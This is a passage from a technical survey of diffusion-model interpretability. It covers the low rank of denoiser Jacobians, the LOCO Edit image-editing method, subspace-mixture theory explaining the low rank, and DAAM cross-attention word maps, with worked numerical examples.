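The first r directions thus account for about 98% of the total squared singular values. The rank ratio is r divided by the number of elements in the image.

The researchers measured the rank ratio in a UNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs; in two versions of the transformer U-ViT, one trained on faces and one on ImageNet; and in DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model. For each model, they generated pictures from 15 random starting noises and averaged the results. The rank ratio was close to 1 near the clean image and near pure noise, but below 0.1 for every model between t = 0.2 and t = 0.7.

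The rank is expected to be high near the clean image, because a denoiser that receives no noise should return its input, so every change to the input appears in the output. The rank is also high near pure noise, where Park and colleagues found a few dominant directions. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Park and colleagues measured the map to the bottleneck and summed the activations over positions.

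A ratio of 0.1 is less restrictive than "low rank" may suggest. A 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so a tenth is still about 307 directions, and for the 64 by 64 pixel pictures it is about 1,229. A person could not look through that many edits for every photograph and noise level.

The figure also depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose a Jacobian for a CIFAR-10 picture has 10 singular values of 10 and 3,062 of 0.1. The squares of the first ten add up to 1,000 and the rest to about 31, so the ten account for 97% of the total. The formula's threshold of 0.99 requires 98%, which takes about 1,000 of the small values as well and gives a rank ratio of 0.33. With a threshold of 0.95, the ten would be enough, and the same Jacobian would have a ratio of 0.003. Counting the values above 1 would also give ten. Rank ratios are therefore comparable only between studies that use the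 same rule, although this problem does not affect the U-shape within one study.

Next, Chen's group tested whether the denoiser responds in proportion to the size of a change. They compared the true prediction for x_t + lambda v, where v has length 1, with the linear estimate

predicted x_0 + lambda J_t v

The two had nearly the same length and direction at noise levels of about 0.7, even for lambda = 40. That is a large step on CIFAR-10, where pure noise has a typical length of about 55. Near the clean image, the same step produced much larger errors.

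The test is easier to pass than it looks, because it compares whole predicted images rather than the changes in them. Suppose a prediction has length 30 and a step changes it by 3 in a perpendicular direction, but the linear estimate shows no change. The estimate's cosine similarity with the true prediction is still 0.995. If v is random, it also lies mostly in directions that barely affect the denoiser's output, so there is little change to get wrong. Comparing the actual change with lambda J_t v along the leading singular vectors would be a stricter test. The editing results provide some of this evidence, since edits in sample pictures grew with lambda and reversed when its sign changed.

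Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, have since examined the leading directions in larger diffusion transformers. They compared three SiT models trained on the same ImageNet photographs, computing the ten strongest directions for 100 noisy images at each noise level. Because the Jacobian is almost symmetric, its eigenvalues play nearly the same role here as singular values. Models that generated better pictures had larger leading eigenvalues, most clearly at high and intermediate noise, even though the models' errors in predicting the clean image hardly differed.

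They then changed the training to alter the Jacobian. Strengthening the response along the main directions improved the generated images, and so did suppressing the response to random patterns. Doing both worked best. This suggests that a selective response helps a model generate good images. But ten directions give little information about the total rank. The researchers also used the directions only to show variations in the predicted clean image, not to edit finished pictures.

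### LOCO Edit, step by step

Chen and colleagues used these measurements to build an editing method, LOCO Edit (short for low-rank controllable editing). It is designed to change one region of a photograph without changing the rest. It changes the eyes in a portrait as follows.

1. Invert the photograph with DDIM to a noise level t, usually between 0.5 and 0.7. The choice for celebrity faces was 0.6.
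2. Compute the predicted clean image and mark the eyes in it with a mask. The mask can come with the dataset or from a segmentation program.
3. Take only the rows of J_t that affect the eyes, compute the five leading right singular vectors of this smaller matrix, and choose one of them, v.
4. Do the same for the rows that affect the rest of the picture, and place the five leading vectors in a matrix V_out.
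5. Remove from v everything that it has in common with those five, then rescale the result to length 1:

   v_p = v - V_out V_out^T v

6. Add lambda v_p to the noisy image and let the sampler finish.

Suppose the noisy image has three elements, v is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the rest of the picture responds only to (0, 1, 0). Step 5 subtracts (0, 0.6, 0), leaving (0.8, 0, 0), which becomes (1, 0, 0) after rescaling. The edit no longer affects the rest of the picture, but it loses part of the original direction.

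Low rank helps in the fifth step. If the rest of the picture responded equally to every direction, the subtraction would leave nothing of v. In practice the method removes only five directions, although the rank measurements allow hundreds. Sample pictures suggest that removing five is enough to make the edit noticeably more local.

The strength lambda usually lies between -15 and 15. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the noise at these levels has a length of more than 400, so the added pattern is less than 4% as long. A person would not see the change in the noisy image.

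Chen's group also tried editing at the bottleneck and using the Jacobian of the predicted noise. For a fixed noisy image, changes at the bottleneck had far less effect on the predicted clean image, and a single edit there was hardly visible. Asyrp also edits the bottleneck, but at many steps. A mask is also easy to apply to a predicted picture, but not to bottleneck activations. The Jacobian of the predicted noise has high rank exactly where J_t has low rank, so few directions leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

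### What the human ratings compare

The researchers compared LOCO Edit with other methods on celebrity faces. Participants saw 15 edits per method and counted an edit as a local success if exactly one major feature, such as the eyes, hair or mouth, changed. To test transfer, the researchers applied the positive and negative versions of each direction to three other faces, giving 90 cases. A transfer counted as a success if the same features changed in the original face and the new one.

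| Method | Local success | Transfer success | LPIPS (lower = closer to original) | SSIM (higher = closer) | Time to find a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO Edit | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 79 s |
| Blended Diffusion | 0.55 | not possible | 0.03 | 0.94 | 120 s |
| Asyrp | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 475 s |
| Jacobian of predicted noise | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 44 s |
| NoiseCLR | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 1 day |
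| Pullback | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 8 s |

Blended Diffusion uses CLIP to change the area inside a mask. NoiseCLR learns directions from 100 images.

Blended Diffusion kept pictures closer to the original, as measured by both LPIPS and SSIM. Part of this advantage may come from failed edits, because an unchanged photograph would score perfectly on both measures, and in several of the sample pictures Blended Diffusion failed to make the change inside the mask.

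The local success rate favours methods designed for local edits. Asyrp and the pullback method don't use a mask, and an edit that makes someone look older will normally change both skin and hair. The criterion counts this as a failure, even if the person looks convincingly older. With 15 edits per method, LOCO Edit's lead over Blended Diffusion is only about four edits. The results are good evidence that LOCO Edit can confine a change to one feature, but weaker evidence that its directions are more meaningful.

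Transfer succeeded more often than the original edits, which can happen because the two were judged by different criteria. A direction that changes both the eyes and the mouth fails the local test, but its transfer counts as a success if it has the same effect on another face.

The high transfer rate also contrasts with Park's finding that directions transfer poorly at a noise level of 0.6. One likely reason is that LOCO Edit's directions are tied to a place in the picture. The patterns for eyes, lips and noses look like those features, and the celebrity photographs are cropped so that the features are always in nearly the same position. Chen's group found that directions still worked after moderate changes in position and shape, and on faces from other datasets, but did almost nothing on pictures without the relevant feature. This last result suggests that the pattern for an eye acts on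 an eye the denoiser already predicts, rather than painting a new one onto the picture.

### Adding a prompt

The leading singular vectors do not include every edit a user may want. Chen's group could not easily find directions that add glasses or make hair curly. For text-to-image models, they therefore developed T-LOCO Edit, which takes either a mask alone, as before, or a mask and an editing prompt.

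In the version with a prompt, the method predicts the clean image twice from the same noisy image, once for "portrait of a man" and once with the additional influence of "portrait of a man with glasses". The difference between the predictions inside the mask, d, is the desired change. The next step converts it into a change to the noisy image:

v = J_t^T d = sum of sigma_i (u_i · d) v_i

J_t is the Jacobian of the prediction that includes the editing prompt. The method gives an input pattern v_i a large weight if the denoiser responds strongly to it and its effect u_i resembles the desired change. It then removes the directions that affect the rest of the picture, adds the result to the noisy image at one noise level, and finishes denoising with the original prompt. The word "glasses" does not directly influence these later steps, so any glasses in the finished picture must come from the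 change to the noisy image.

The researchers demonstrated this with DeepFloyd IF, Stable Diffusion and a fast variant called a latent consistency model. They present it as a way to study these models and do not claim that it beats other text-guided editors. They edited images only with models that use UNets. For transformers, they measured only rank and linearity and left editing to future work.

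*ELROND* applies similar mathematics to the prompt. It adds noise to one picture of a concept, compares the denoiser's prediction with a second picture of the same concept, and multiplies the difference by the transpose of the Jacobian with respect to the prompt's vectors. This removes any part of the difference that the prompt cannot control. The resulting directions describe what the text input can change, whereas LOCO Edit's describe how the denoiser responds to the noisy image. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) derives editing directions from the weights of the self-attention layers, so it needs no example images.

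### What makes a direction semantic?

With the method of Park and colleagues and with LOCO Edit without a prompt, a person has to name each singular vector after seeing the edit, as with the bottleneck directions found without labels. These methods select directions by the size of their effect on pixel values or bottleneck activations. A wink affects fewer pixels than a change of hair colour, but people may consider the wink just as important.

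A good denoiser also makes editing directions easy to name. It turns almost any surviving pattern into a plausible picture, and two plausible portraits of the same person usually differ in something that has a name. If a mask confines the difference to the eyes, a viewer will call it larger eyes, narrower eyes or a different gaze, so part of the name comes from the choice of mask.

Individual singular vectors can be arbitrary as well. If two singular values are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of their vectors are equally valid. One direction might open the mouth and the other turn the head, or each might do some of both. Park's group found the singular values more evenly spread at lower noise levels, so a vector's place in the order means little there. The Jacobian more reliably determines the space that the leading vectors span. This agrees with the control experiment,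 in which even a random direction gave a recognisable change after projection onto that space.

A direction's name is more convincing if it also fits new edits. If a viewer names a direction "larger eyes" after one edit, it should enlarge other people's eyes too, and shrink them when its sign is reversed. LOCO Edit's transfer test partly checks this, but its participants judged only whether the same features had changed, so a direction that enlarged one person's eyes and narrowed another's could still have passed. In a stricter test, one group would name a direction from a few edits, and a second group, unaware of the name, would describe its effect on new faces.

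With T-LOCO Edit, the user names the edit before the method finds a direction. If the user asks for glasses, the result either has them or does not, which leaves less room for interpretation afterward. But the text input helps choose the direction, so a successful edit does not show that "glasses" was one of the denoiser's own main directions.

Even a well-tested direction only describes how the denoiser as a whole responds to its input. If adding the pattern to the noisy image changes the eyes, that is good causal evidence that the picture depends on the pattern. But the pattern is not an internal state of the network, and the experiment does not show which layers recognise the eyes or how they represent them.

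## Why the denoiser responds to so few directions

LOCO Edit can leave most of a photograph unchanged because, at intermediate noise levels, the denoiser does not respond to most small changes in the noisy image. Chen and colleagues give one reason for this using a simple mathematical model. They assume that all clean images lie in a few flat, low-dimensional subspaces, derive the best possible denoiser for such images, and prove that it can respond to changes in only a few directions. Real photographs do not fit this assumption exactly, and trained denoisers differ from the ideal one in several ways.

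### The ideal denoiser for images in a few subspaces

A subspace of ten dimensions contains all the pictures that can be made by adding up ten fixed patterns in different amounts. The data model has K subspaces at right angles to one another. The columns of a matrix M_k are the patterns that span subspace k, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Every clean image comes from one subspace, with equal probability for each, and the amounts of its patterns are independent Gaussians with variance 1. This distribution is called a mixture of low-rank Gaussians.

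If the denoiser knew which subspace an image came from, it could discard everything outside that subspace as noise. It would project the noisy image onto the subspace, which gives M_k M_k^T x_t, and multiply by sqrt(alpha_t) to allow for the noise that remains inside. Since it doesn't know the subspace, it has to average over all of them:

predicted x_0 = sqrt(alpha_t) (w_1 M_1 M_1^T x_t + ... + w_K M_K M_K^T x_t)

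w_k is proportional to exp( alpha_t ||M_k^T x_t||^2 / (2 (1 - alpha_t)) )

The weights add up to 1, and each is the probability that the image came from that subspace. A subspace gets a large weight if the noisy image has a long projection onto it. (This formula for the weights holds when all the subspaces have the same dimension. Otherwise each needs an extra factor of (1 - alpha_t)^(r_k / 2), where r_k is the dimension of subspace k.)

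Suppose an image has only three elements, and the two subspaces are the lines along the first and second axes. With alpha_t = 0.5 and x_t = (2, 0.5, 0.3), the squared lengths of the projections are 4 and 0.25. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.13, which gives weights of 0.867 and 0.133. The predicted clean image is therefore

0.707 × (0.867 × 2, 0.133 × 0.5, 0) = (1.226, 0.047, 0)

No clean image has a third coordinate, so the 0.3 must be noise. Replacing it with 3 would change neither the projections nor the weights, and the prediction would stay the same. The Jacobian at this point is

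| | Change in element 1 of x_t | Change in element 2 | Change in element 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on predicted element 1 | 0.939 | -0.082 | 0 |
| Effect on predicted element 2 | -0.082 | 0.114 | 0 |
| Effect on predicted element 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The negative entries come from the weights. Raising the second element makes the second line more probable, which lowers the first element of the prediction.

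The same reasoning works for any number of subspaces. The prediction is always a sum of patterns from the K subspaces, so every change in it lies in the space they span together. This limits the rank of the Jacobian:

rank(J_t) <= r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_K

With 20 subspaces of ten dimensions each, the rank cannot exceed 200, however many pixels the image has. The limit is the sum of the subspaces' dimensions because a change to the noisy image can shift weight between subspaces as well as move the prediction within one.

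Chen and colleagues also prove that, for small steps, the error of the linear estimate is proportional to alpha_t / (1 - alpha_t). The error therefore shrinks as the noise increases, as it did in their measurements. The estimate can still be wrong for large steps. If the second element in the example rises from 0.5 to 2.5, the linear estimate is (1.063, 0.276), but the true prediction is (0.347, 1.335), because the second line is now more probable. A similar switch between kinds of image may explain some of the abrupt changes that Park and colleagues saw in Stable Diffusion.

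### The strongest directions are the most uncertain ones

A more general result does not require subspaces at all. If the denoiser returns the exact average of the clean images compatible with x_t, then

J_t = sqrt(alpha_t) / (1 - alpha_t) × Cov(x_0 given x_t)

The last term is the posterior covariance, a matrix that describes how those compatible clean images vary around their average. The derivation, which Graikos and colleagues write out in full, starts with the probability of each candidate image. Adding a small pattern v to the noisy image changes the logarithm of a candidate's probability by

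sqrt(alpha_t) / (1 - alpha_t) × (candidate - average) · v

Candidates that differ from the average in the direction of v become more probable, and candidates on the opposite side become less probable. This shifts the average, and the shift is largest along directions in which the candidates differ most. In the three-element example, the first element has a posterior variance of 0.664. Multiplying this variance by 0.707 / 0.5 gives 0.939, the first entry of the Jacobian.

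The top directions of the Jacobian are therefore the features that the noisy image leaves most uncertain. Suppose the noise hides whether a person's mouth is open. Portraits with open and closed mouths are then both compatible with the image, so a faint pattern resembling an open mouth can shift their average toward an open mouth. Once the mouth is clearly visible, the compatible portraits all show the same mouth position, and the same pattern has little effect. This explains the earlier finding that directions change large features at high noise and details at lower noise, since large features become certain first.

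The denoiser's errors also lie mostly along the top directions, because the covariance of the difference between the true image and the prediction is the posterior covariance. Graikos and colleagues used this in their training experiments to strengthen the top directions. They perturbed the input with the model's own error, so they didn't have to compute the directions at every step.

A covariance matrix is always symmetric, so an asymmetric Jacobian is a sign that the denoiser departs from the ideal. Chen and colleagues found that the Jacobian of a UNet trained on CIFAR-10 was close to symmetric below t = 0.1 and between 0.6 and 0.7, but less so elsewhere. The identity is therefore only a rough approximation over much of the low-rank range (t = 0.2 to 0.7).

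The theory also explains the low rank better than it explains why the directions are semantic. Chen and colleagues prove that, as the image approaches pure noise, the leading output directions span all the subspaces of the data, and they use this to explain why the directions are semantic. But the proof applies in the limit of pure noise, while they edit between 0.5 and 0.7. It also identifies only the whole space of possible changes. The theory assumes that every direction within a subspace has the same variance, so it gives no reason to expect a direction for "larger eyes" rather than an arbitrary mixture of larger eyes and a narrower nose.

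### Learning the subspaces from examples

The ideal denoiser already knows the subspaces, whereas a real one has to learn them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, study a simplified network that can only project its input onto patterns it has learned. With a single subspace, they prove that training this network to remove noise is equivalent to choosing the patterns U that maximise

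sum over training images of ||U^T x||^2

Training is equivalent to principal component analysis when there is one subspace and to subspace clustering when there are several. Subspace clustering is the problem of sorting images into groups and fitting a subspace to each.

The equivalence lets us calculate how many images the network needs. Learning a subspace of d dimensions takes at least d images, since fewer cannot span it. With enough images, the network recovers the subspace up to an error that depends on the noise in the training data. By contrast, learning an arbitrary distribution takes a number of images that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For several subspaces, the number of images that guarantees success still grows roughly in proportion to d, but it also grows with the sixth power of the number of subspaces. For a thousand subspaces, that factor alone is 10^18,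 so the guarantee is of little use for a varied collection of photographs.

The proof for several subspaces relies on strong simplifications. It assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular and of equal size, and that the network assigns each training image to exactly one of them. The network uses the clean image to make this assignment, which a real denoiser can't do because it never receives the clean image.

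Wang and colleagues then trained ordinary UNets on four sets of photographs and estimated the intrinsic dimension of each set, which is roughly the number of ways its images can vary. The estimates were 10.8 for CIFAR-10, 11.5 for the celebrity faces of CelebA, 15.8 for another set of faces and 16.7 for animal faces. A model counted as generalising if more than 95% of its pictures differed sufficiently from every training image. The researchers plotted the share of new pictures against the number of training images divided by the intrinsic dimension, and the four datasets followed nearly the same curve. Dividing by the square of the dimension gave a worse fit. These results support the proportional relationship only over a narrow range, because the largest dimension is about 1.5 times the smallest.

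Real networks need far more images than the theoretical minimum. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of UNets on non-overlapping sets of CelebA faces and gave both networks the same starting noise. With up to 100 images per set, each network reproduced its own training images. With 1,000, the networks produced distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, they generated nearly identical new faces. This is strong evidence that they had learned something about faces in general, but it took thousands of images for each of the 11.5 estimated dimensions.

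Wang and colleagues also tested the assumption about the data. They built a Gaussian mixture denoiser directly from the means and covariances of groups of training images, and compared its pictures with those a UNet generated from the same noise. On small pictures of clothing, its output was 21% closer to the UNet's than that of a baseline using a single Gaussian for the whole dataset, but on faces it was only 3% closer. On CIFAR-10 and faces, it kept the overall structure but lost the fine detail. Flat subspaces therefore describe the coarse content of photographs much better than the fine detail.

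### Why the measured rank is high at both ends

The theorem limits the rank at every noise level, but the measured rank was nearly full at both ends of the noise range. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this discrepancy. The two ends probably have different explanations.

Near the clean image, the assumption of exact subspaces is the likely problem. Real photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, because of texture and camera noise. For a Gaussian direction with variance v, the ideal denoiser keeps the fraction

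v / (v + q), where q = (1 - alpha_t) / alpha_t

Let q be the variance of the noise relative to the image. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 numbers, has a variance of 1 along 30 directions and 0.0025 along all the others. At q = 1, a perfect denoiser would keep half of any change along the 30 main directions and about 0.25% along the others. Its numerical rank would be 30 under the 98% rule that Chen and colleagues use. At a low noise level of q = 0.0001, it would keep almost all of any change along the main directions and 96% along the others, so its rank would be about 3,000, which is nearly full.

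This doesn't explain the high rank near pure noise. As q grows, the response along the minor directions stays about 400 times weaker than along the main ones, so the rank should remain at 30. Network errors are a more likely cause. Computing the predicted clean image involves dividing by sqrt(alpha_t), which magnifies errors in the predicted noise at the same time as the true response weakens.

At alpha_t = 0.01, the ideal response along each of the 30 main directions is 0.1. If the derivative of the predicted noise is wrong by 0.001 along each of the other 3,042, the Jacobian has a false response of about 0.01 along each of them. The squares of these false responses add up to about the same total as those of the 30 real ones. Chen and colleagues list approximation error as one difference between theory and practice, but they don't measure how much of the high rank it causes.

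### Why features are most useful at intermediate noise

The same kind of model may explain why features in the part-matching studies worked best on moderately noisy images. In *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add weak variation outside an image's own subspace. The subspace represents the class, such as "dog", and the weak variation represents details that don't help to identify it, such as the background. If the class directions have variance 1 and the others have variance delta^2, the denoiser keeps 1 / (1 + q) of the first and delta^2 / (delta^2 + q) of the second. As noise increases, the denoiser therefore loses the irrelevant details faster than the class information.

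Too much noise makes the class itself uncertain. Li and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate signal-to-noise ratio for the features. Apart from a factor that changes little, it is

[ (1 + (q / delta^2) h(w_right)) / (1 + (q / delta^2) h(w_wrong)) ]^2

where h(w) = (1 - delta^2) w + delta^2. The average weight on the correct class is w_right, and w_wrong is the average weight on any other class.

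With delta = 0.2, as in one of the simulations, the expression equals 1 when there is no noise. If the denoiser still assigns all the weight to one class, the expression rises to 3.7 at q = 0.04 and to 54 at q = 0.36. At very high noise, all classes get the same weight and the expression falls back to 1. The best features therefore come from a noise level that hides the background details but not the class.

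Li and colleagues compared this account with diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both the measured signal-to-noise ratio and the accuracy of linear probes peaked at intermediate noise. They also trained UNets on sets of 256 to 32,768 CIFAR-10 images. With small training sets, the peak disappeared and accuracy fell as the noise increased. With 4,096 images, the peak was present early in training and faded as the model began to copy its training images. The mathematics covers only models that have learned the true distribution, so the link between the missing peak and memorisation is an experimental finding.

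The theory concerns the class of an image, so it does not explain geometric matching, which depends on fine detail and worked best without added noise. The simplified network also has only one hidden layer, so the theory cannot predict which block of a UNet has the best features.

### Directions that follow the contours of an image

Flat subspaces are not the only reason for a denoiser to respond to few directions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues give a more general one, based on the training loss. For a picture of d elements with added noise of variance q, the average squared error of a denoiser f equals the average of

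2q × trace(J) + ||noisy image - f(noisy image)||^2 - q d

The trace is the sum of the Jacobian's eigenvalues, so the first term penalises responding to many directions. The second term penalises changing the input too much. To achieve a low error, a network has to respond only where the picture carries enough signal. For the ideal denoiser, the error equals q times the average sum of the eigenvalues, so accurate denoising requires a small total response.

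The researchers examined UNets without additive constants. The output of such a network is exactly its Jacobian multiplied by the noisy image:

f(x) = lambda_1 (e_1 · x) e_1 + lambda_2 (e_2 · x) e_2 + ...

The network in effect measures how much of each pattern e_i the image contains, multiplies that amount by a shrinkage factor lambda_i, and adds the scaled patterns together. Both the patterns and the shrinkage factors depend on the image.

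In a UNet trained on 100,000 faces, the leading patterns were ripples along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas, with finer ripples at smaller eigenvalues. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. They are defined by edges and smooth areas, not anatomy, but a ripple along a jawline can move its edge, and a viewer might describe the result as a different jaw.

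To find out whether these patterns come from faces or from the network, the researchers trained UNets on pictures of a single disk. The pictures varied in five dimensions: the disk's horizontal and vertical position, its size, its brightness and the brightness of the background. At low noise, an ideal denoiser should therefore respond to five directions. The UNet's five leading patterns matched these closely, but it also responded to ripples along the edge of the disk and in the background. The number of extra directions grew as the noise fell, and they let through noise that an ideal denoiser would have removed. Since the data cannot explain these extra directions, they must come from the network.

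In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way. This preserved the data's dimension and all the statistical relationships between pixels but destroyed the smooth contours, and the UNet denoised the shuffled faces much less accurately. Low dimension is therefore not enough for good denoising, because the data also have to suit the network.

Mathematicians know that similar ripples are nearly optimal for pictures of smooth regions with smooth boundaries. On these pictures, the UNet's error fell at about the best possible rate as the noise decreased. Photographs resemble such pictures more than they resemble shuffled pixels, which probably helps explain why UNets learn photographs from relatively few examples.

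The preference for harmonic patterns may not extend to transformers. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) examines which directions an architecture favours at the start of training. Its results for convolutional UNets support the harmonic account, but DiT, a diffusion transformer, did not appear to favour harmonic patterns. Low rank does not seem to depend on this preference, since Chen and colleagues found it in transformers too.

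### A weak response can be a sign of memorisation

A denoiser that has memorised a picture also responds to few directions. If a noisy image matches only one stored picture, the posterior covariance is zero, so small changes to the input do not change the output. Low rank alone is therefore not evidence that a model has learned general features.

*JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to find the parts of a generated image that the model copied from its training data. Kim and Lee had earlier looked for small entries on the diagonal of the Jacobian, where each entry measures how strongly a predicted pixel depends on the same pixel in the noisy image. But smooth areas can also have small entries. If the denoiser predicts each pixel of a plain wall by averaging 100 noisy pixels, each diagonal entry is only 0.01, almost the same as the 0 of a memorised pixel. Kim and Lee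 therefore had to subtract the values measured in a run without the prompt or with an earlier version of the model.

Mahajan and colleagues add up each row of the Jacobian instead, after multiplying the matrix by sqrt(alpha_t). For the wall, the 100 entries of 0.01 add up to 1. For a memorised pixel, the sum is still 0. In other words, slightly brightening a region of the noisy image brightens an ordinary region of the prediction but not a copied one. For a uniform region of N pixels whose brightness has variance b, the exact row sum is

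N b alpha_t / (1 - alpha_t + N b alpha_t)

At very high noise, this is close to 0 even for ordinary regions, so the method works only at suitable noise levels.

The researchers compared the resulting maps with the known copied regions in three versions of Stable Diffusion and one diffusion transformer. Their full method, which first checks whether an image contains any copied content, gave the most accurate maps in eight of ten settings. On the transformer, it raised the mIoU from 87.2 to 92.8. These results support the covariance account in large models, because the predicted change in the Jacobian appears in the regions the model copied.

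### Low rank comes from both the data and the network

At intermediate noise, the Jacobian has low rank mainly because of the data. The clean images compatible with a noisy input differ in relatively few ways, and both UNets and transformers learn to respond to those differences. But the trained Jacobian depends on more than the data. The disk experiment shows that a network can add directions that don't come from the data, and the three transformers that Graikos and colleagues compared had different leading eigenvalues even though they were trained on the same photographs.

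The better generators in that comparison had larger eigenvalues. This is consistent with the idea that a good denoiser ignores most changes, because rank depends on how the response is distributed, not on its overall strength. If the leading eigenvalues grow and the others stay the same, the numerical rank can only fall or stay the same. The scores from the training experiments fit this view. Without guidance, a small transformer's FID fell from 59.8 to 54.4 when training strengthened the main directions, to 56.1 when it weakened responses to random patterns, and to 52.4 when it did both. With guidance, suppressing random patterns ten times as strongly also weakened the useful directions and made the images worse than the original model's.

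How a network produces this selective response is easier to see in a much simpler denoiser. Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, built one from a dictionary of small edge patterns, with one unit for each pattern and learned connections between the units. Given a picture of separate line segments arranged along hidden contours, a standard diffusion model had leading directions that joined the segments into continuous lines. The simple model also completes contours, and its Jacobian separates into parts that the researchers can inspect:

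J = D J_units D^T

The dictionary D converts a change in the pixels into changes in the units and then back into pixels. J_units describes how a change spreads between units. In this model, only active units can pass a change on, so the rank of the Jacobian cannot exceed the number of active units and is low when activity is sparse. The connections between edges of similar orientation determine which changes spread along a contour.

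The model denoises greyscale natural images almost as well as standard diffusion networks. A large UNet might get its low rank in the same way, since only some of the channels in its middle block are active for any one image. But Yun and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism only in their small model.

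## Mapping each prompt word onto the image

The Jacobian describes the denoiser as a whole, so it reveals little about what each prompt word does inside it. The cross-attention weights show more about individual words. In 2022, Tang and colleagues introduced DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), which combines these weights into one map per word and is still the usual baseline. The maps often fit the objects in a picture well, but it is harder to tell whether a word caused what appears in the region its map marks.

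### From many small maps to one

For the prompt "monkey with hat walking", DAAM makes the map for "hat" in four steps.

1. While the model generates the picture, record the weights for "hat" at every position, in every head, layer and sampling step.
2. Enlarge each grid of weights to the size of the picture, using smooth interpolation between grid points.
3. Add up the enlarged grids:

   D(x, y) = sum over heads, layers and steps of the weight for "hat" at (x, y)

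4. To get a mask with a sharp outline, keep only the pixels where

   D(x, y) >= tau × (largest value of D)

The cutoff tau lies between 0 and 1. If the largest total for "hat" is 50 and tau is 0.4, the mask contains every pixel with a total of at least 20. The same recording provides the maps for "monkey" and "walking".

The cutoff depends on each word's own maximum, so the mask does not show how much attention the word received overall. If a comma's largest total is only 5, its mask still includes every pixel above 2 and can be as large as the monkey's.

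Tang and colleagues considered measuring a word's influence more directly, either by computing gradients or by changing the prompt slightly and comparing the images. Computing gradients would have required a separate backward pass for every pixel through all the sampling steps. Comparing images did not work because even minor prompt changes produced very different images in pilot experiments. DAAM avoids both problems because it only records attention weights.

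### How well the masks fit

If the map for "hat" is accurate, its mask should cover the hat. To test this, Tang and colleagues generated 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from captions in COCO, a large collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. For another 100, they randomly swapped nouns in the captions, so the captions described scenes the model had probably never seen. Annotators then outlined by hand every object in each picture that a countable noun in its caption named.

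The table gives the mIoU for the realistic captions. CLIPSeg learned from outlined objects and accepts any text, while Mask2Former learned to outline only COCO's 80 classes. STEGO learned without labels.

| Method | COCO classes | All nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Mask covering the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 |
| STEGO | 35.8 | 53.6 |
| DAAM, tau = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 |
| CLIPSeg | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| Mask2Former | 84.0 | 32.5 |

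DAAM comes within 11 to 14 points of CLIPSeg, although Stable Diffusion was not trained to segment images. The comparison with STEGO is less fair, because only DAAM receives the nouns from the prompt. With the swapped nouns, DAAM still scored 60.8 on COCO classes and 58.3 on all nouns, so it does not depend on familiar scenes. Lowering tau to 0.3 made little difference, but raising it to 0.5 reduced the score by about three to six points.

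The test included only objects that the model had drawn. When a requested object is missing from the image, its map tends to have no clear region, according to *D-Fusion* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models to follow prompts.

A word like "running" has no definitive outline in an image, so Tang and colleagues used human ratings to evaluate the maps for other parts of speech. They collected 2,800 word-image pairs, and three people rated each map on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". After the researchers removed words that any rater considered too abstract, six parts of speech had enough ratings. Maps for nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", while those for numerals and adverbs scored nearer to "fair".

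These ratings measure whether a map is plausible but not whether it is specific to its word, because each rater judged one map against one word and did not have to choose between maps. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the map for "quickly" might explain "running" just as well.

### What overlapping maps suggest about language

Tang and colleagues then compared the masks of grammatically linked words in 1,000 COCO captions. The masks overlapped most when the words referred to the same thing, with an average mIoU of 66.6. The masks of nouns joined by "and", such as "a cat and a dog", overlapped much less, at 38.2, presumably because the two objects occupy different parts of the picture.

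But linked words in general scored 43.4, lower than the 47.5 for unrelated words, so overlap alone is a poor sign that two words are grammatically linked. Articles and punctuation may contribute to this result, since their attention is spread widely and the cutoff can give even a weak map a large mask.

The researchers also found that an adjective's mask tended to spread beyond its noun's. The adjective's mask covered 77.6% of the noun's, while the noun's covered only 62.4% of the adjective's. A verb's mask spread even further beyond its object's, covering 75.6% of the object's mask while the object's covered only 46.3% of the verb's. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because a verb describes the surroundings as well as the object. This explanation, like the other findings about grammar so far, rests only on overlap between masks.

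People looked at 1,000 pictures generated from prompts that named either two similar things, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", or two unrelated things, such as "a cake and a bus". They found both objects in 52% of the pictures for similar pairs and 61% for unrelated pairs. Because people identified the objects, this result does not depend on the maps.

Overlap between the maps is a possible explanation. Masks for similar nouns had an average mIoU of 46.7, compared with 22.9 for dissimilar nouns. Both objects appeared in 72% to 78% of the pictures when the overlap was low, compared with only 10% to 36% when it was high. The overlap may have caused the failures or resulted from them. If the model draws a single animal, the maps for "giraffe" and "zebra" may both cover it because the picture contains no other animal.

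Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2024), in *Text Embedding is Not All You Need*, provide evidence that some of the overlap comes first. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, words with similar vectors from the text encoder had similar attention maps from the first denoising step, before any animal had taken shape. The attention formula explains why: two words with nearly equal keys get nearly equal scores at every position. Under some simplifying assumptions, Kim and colleagues derive

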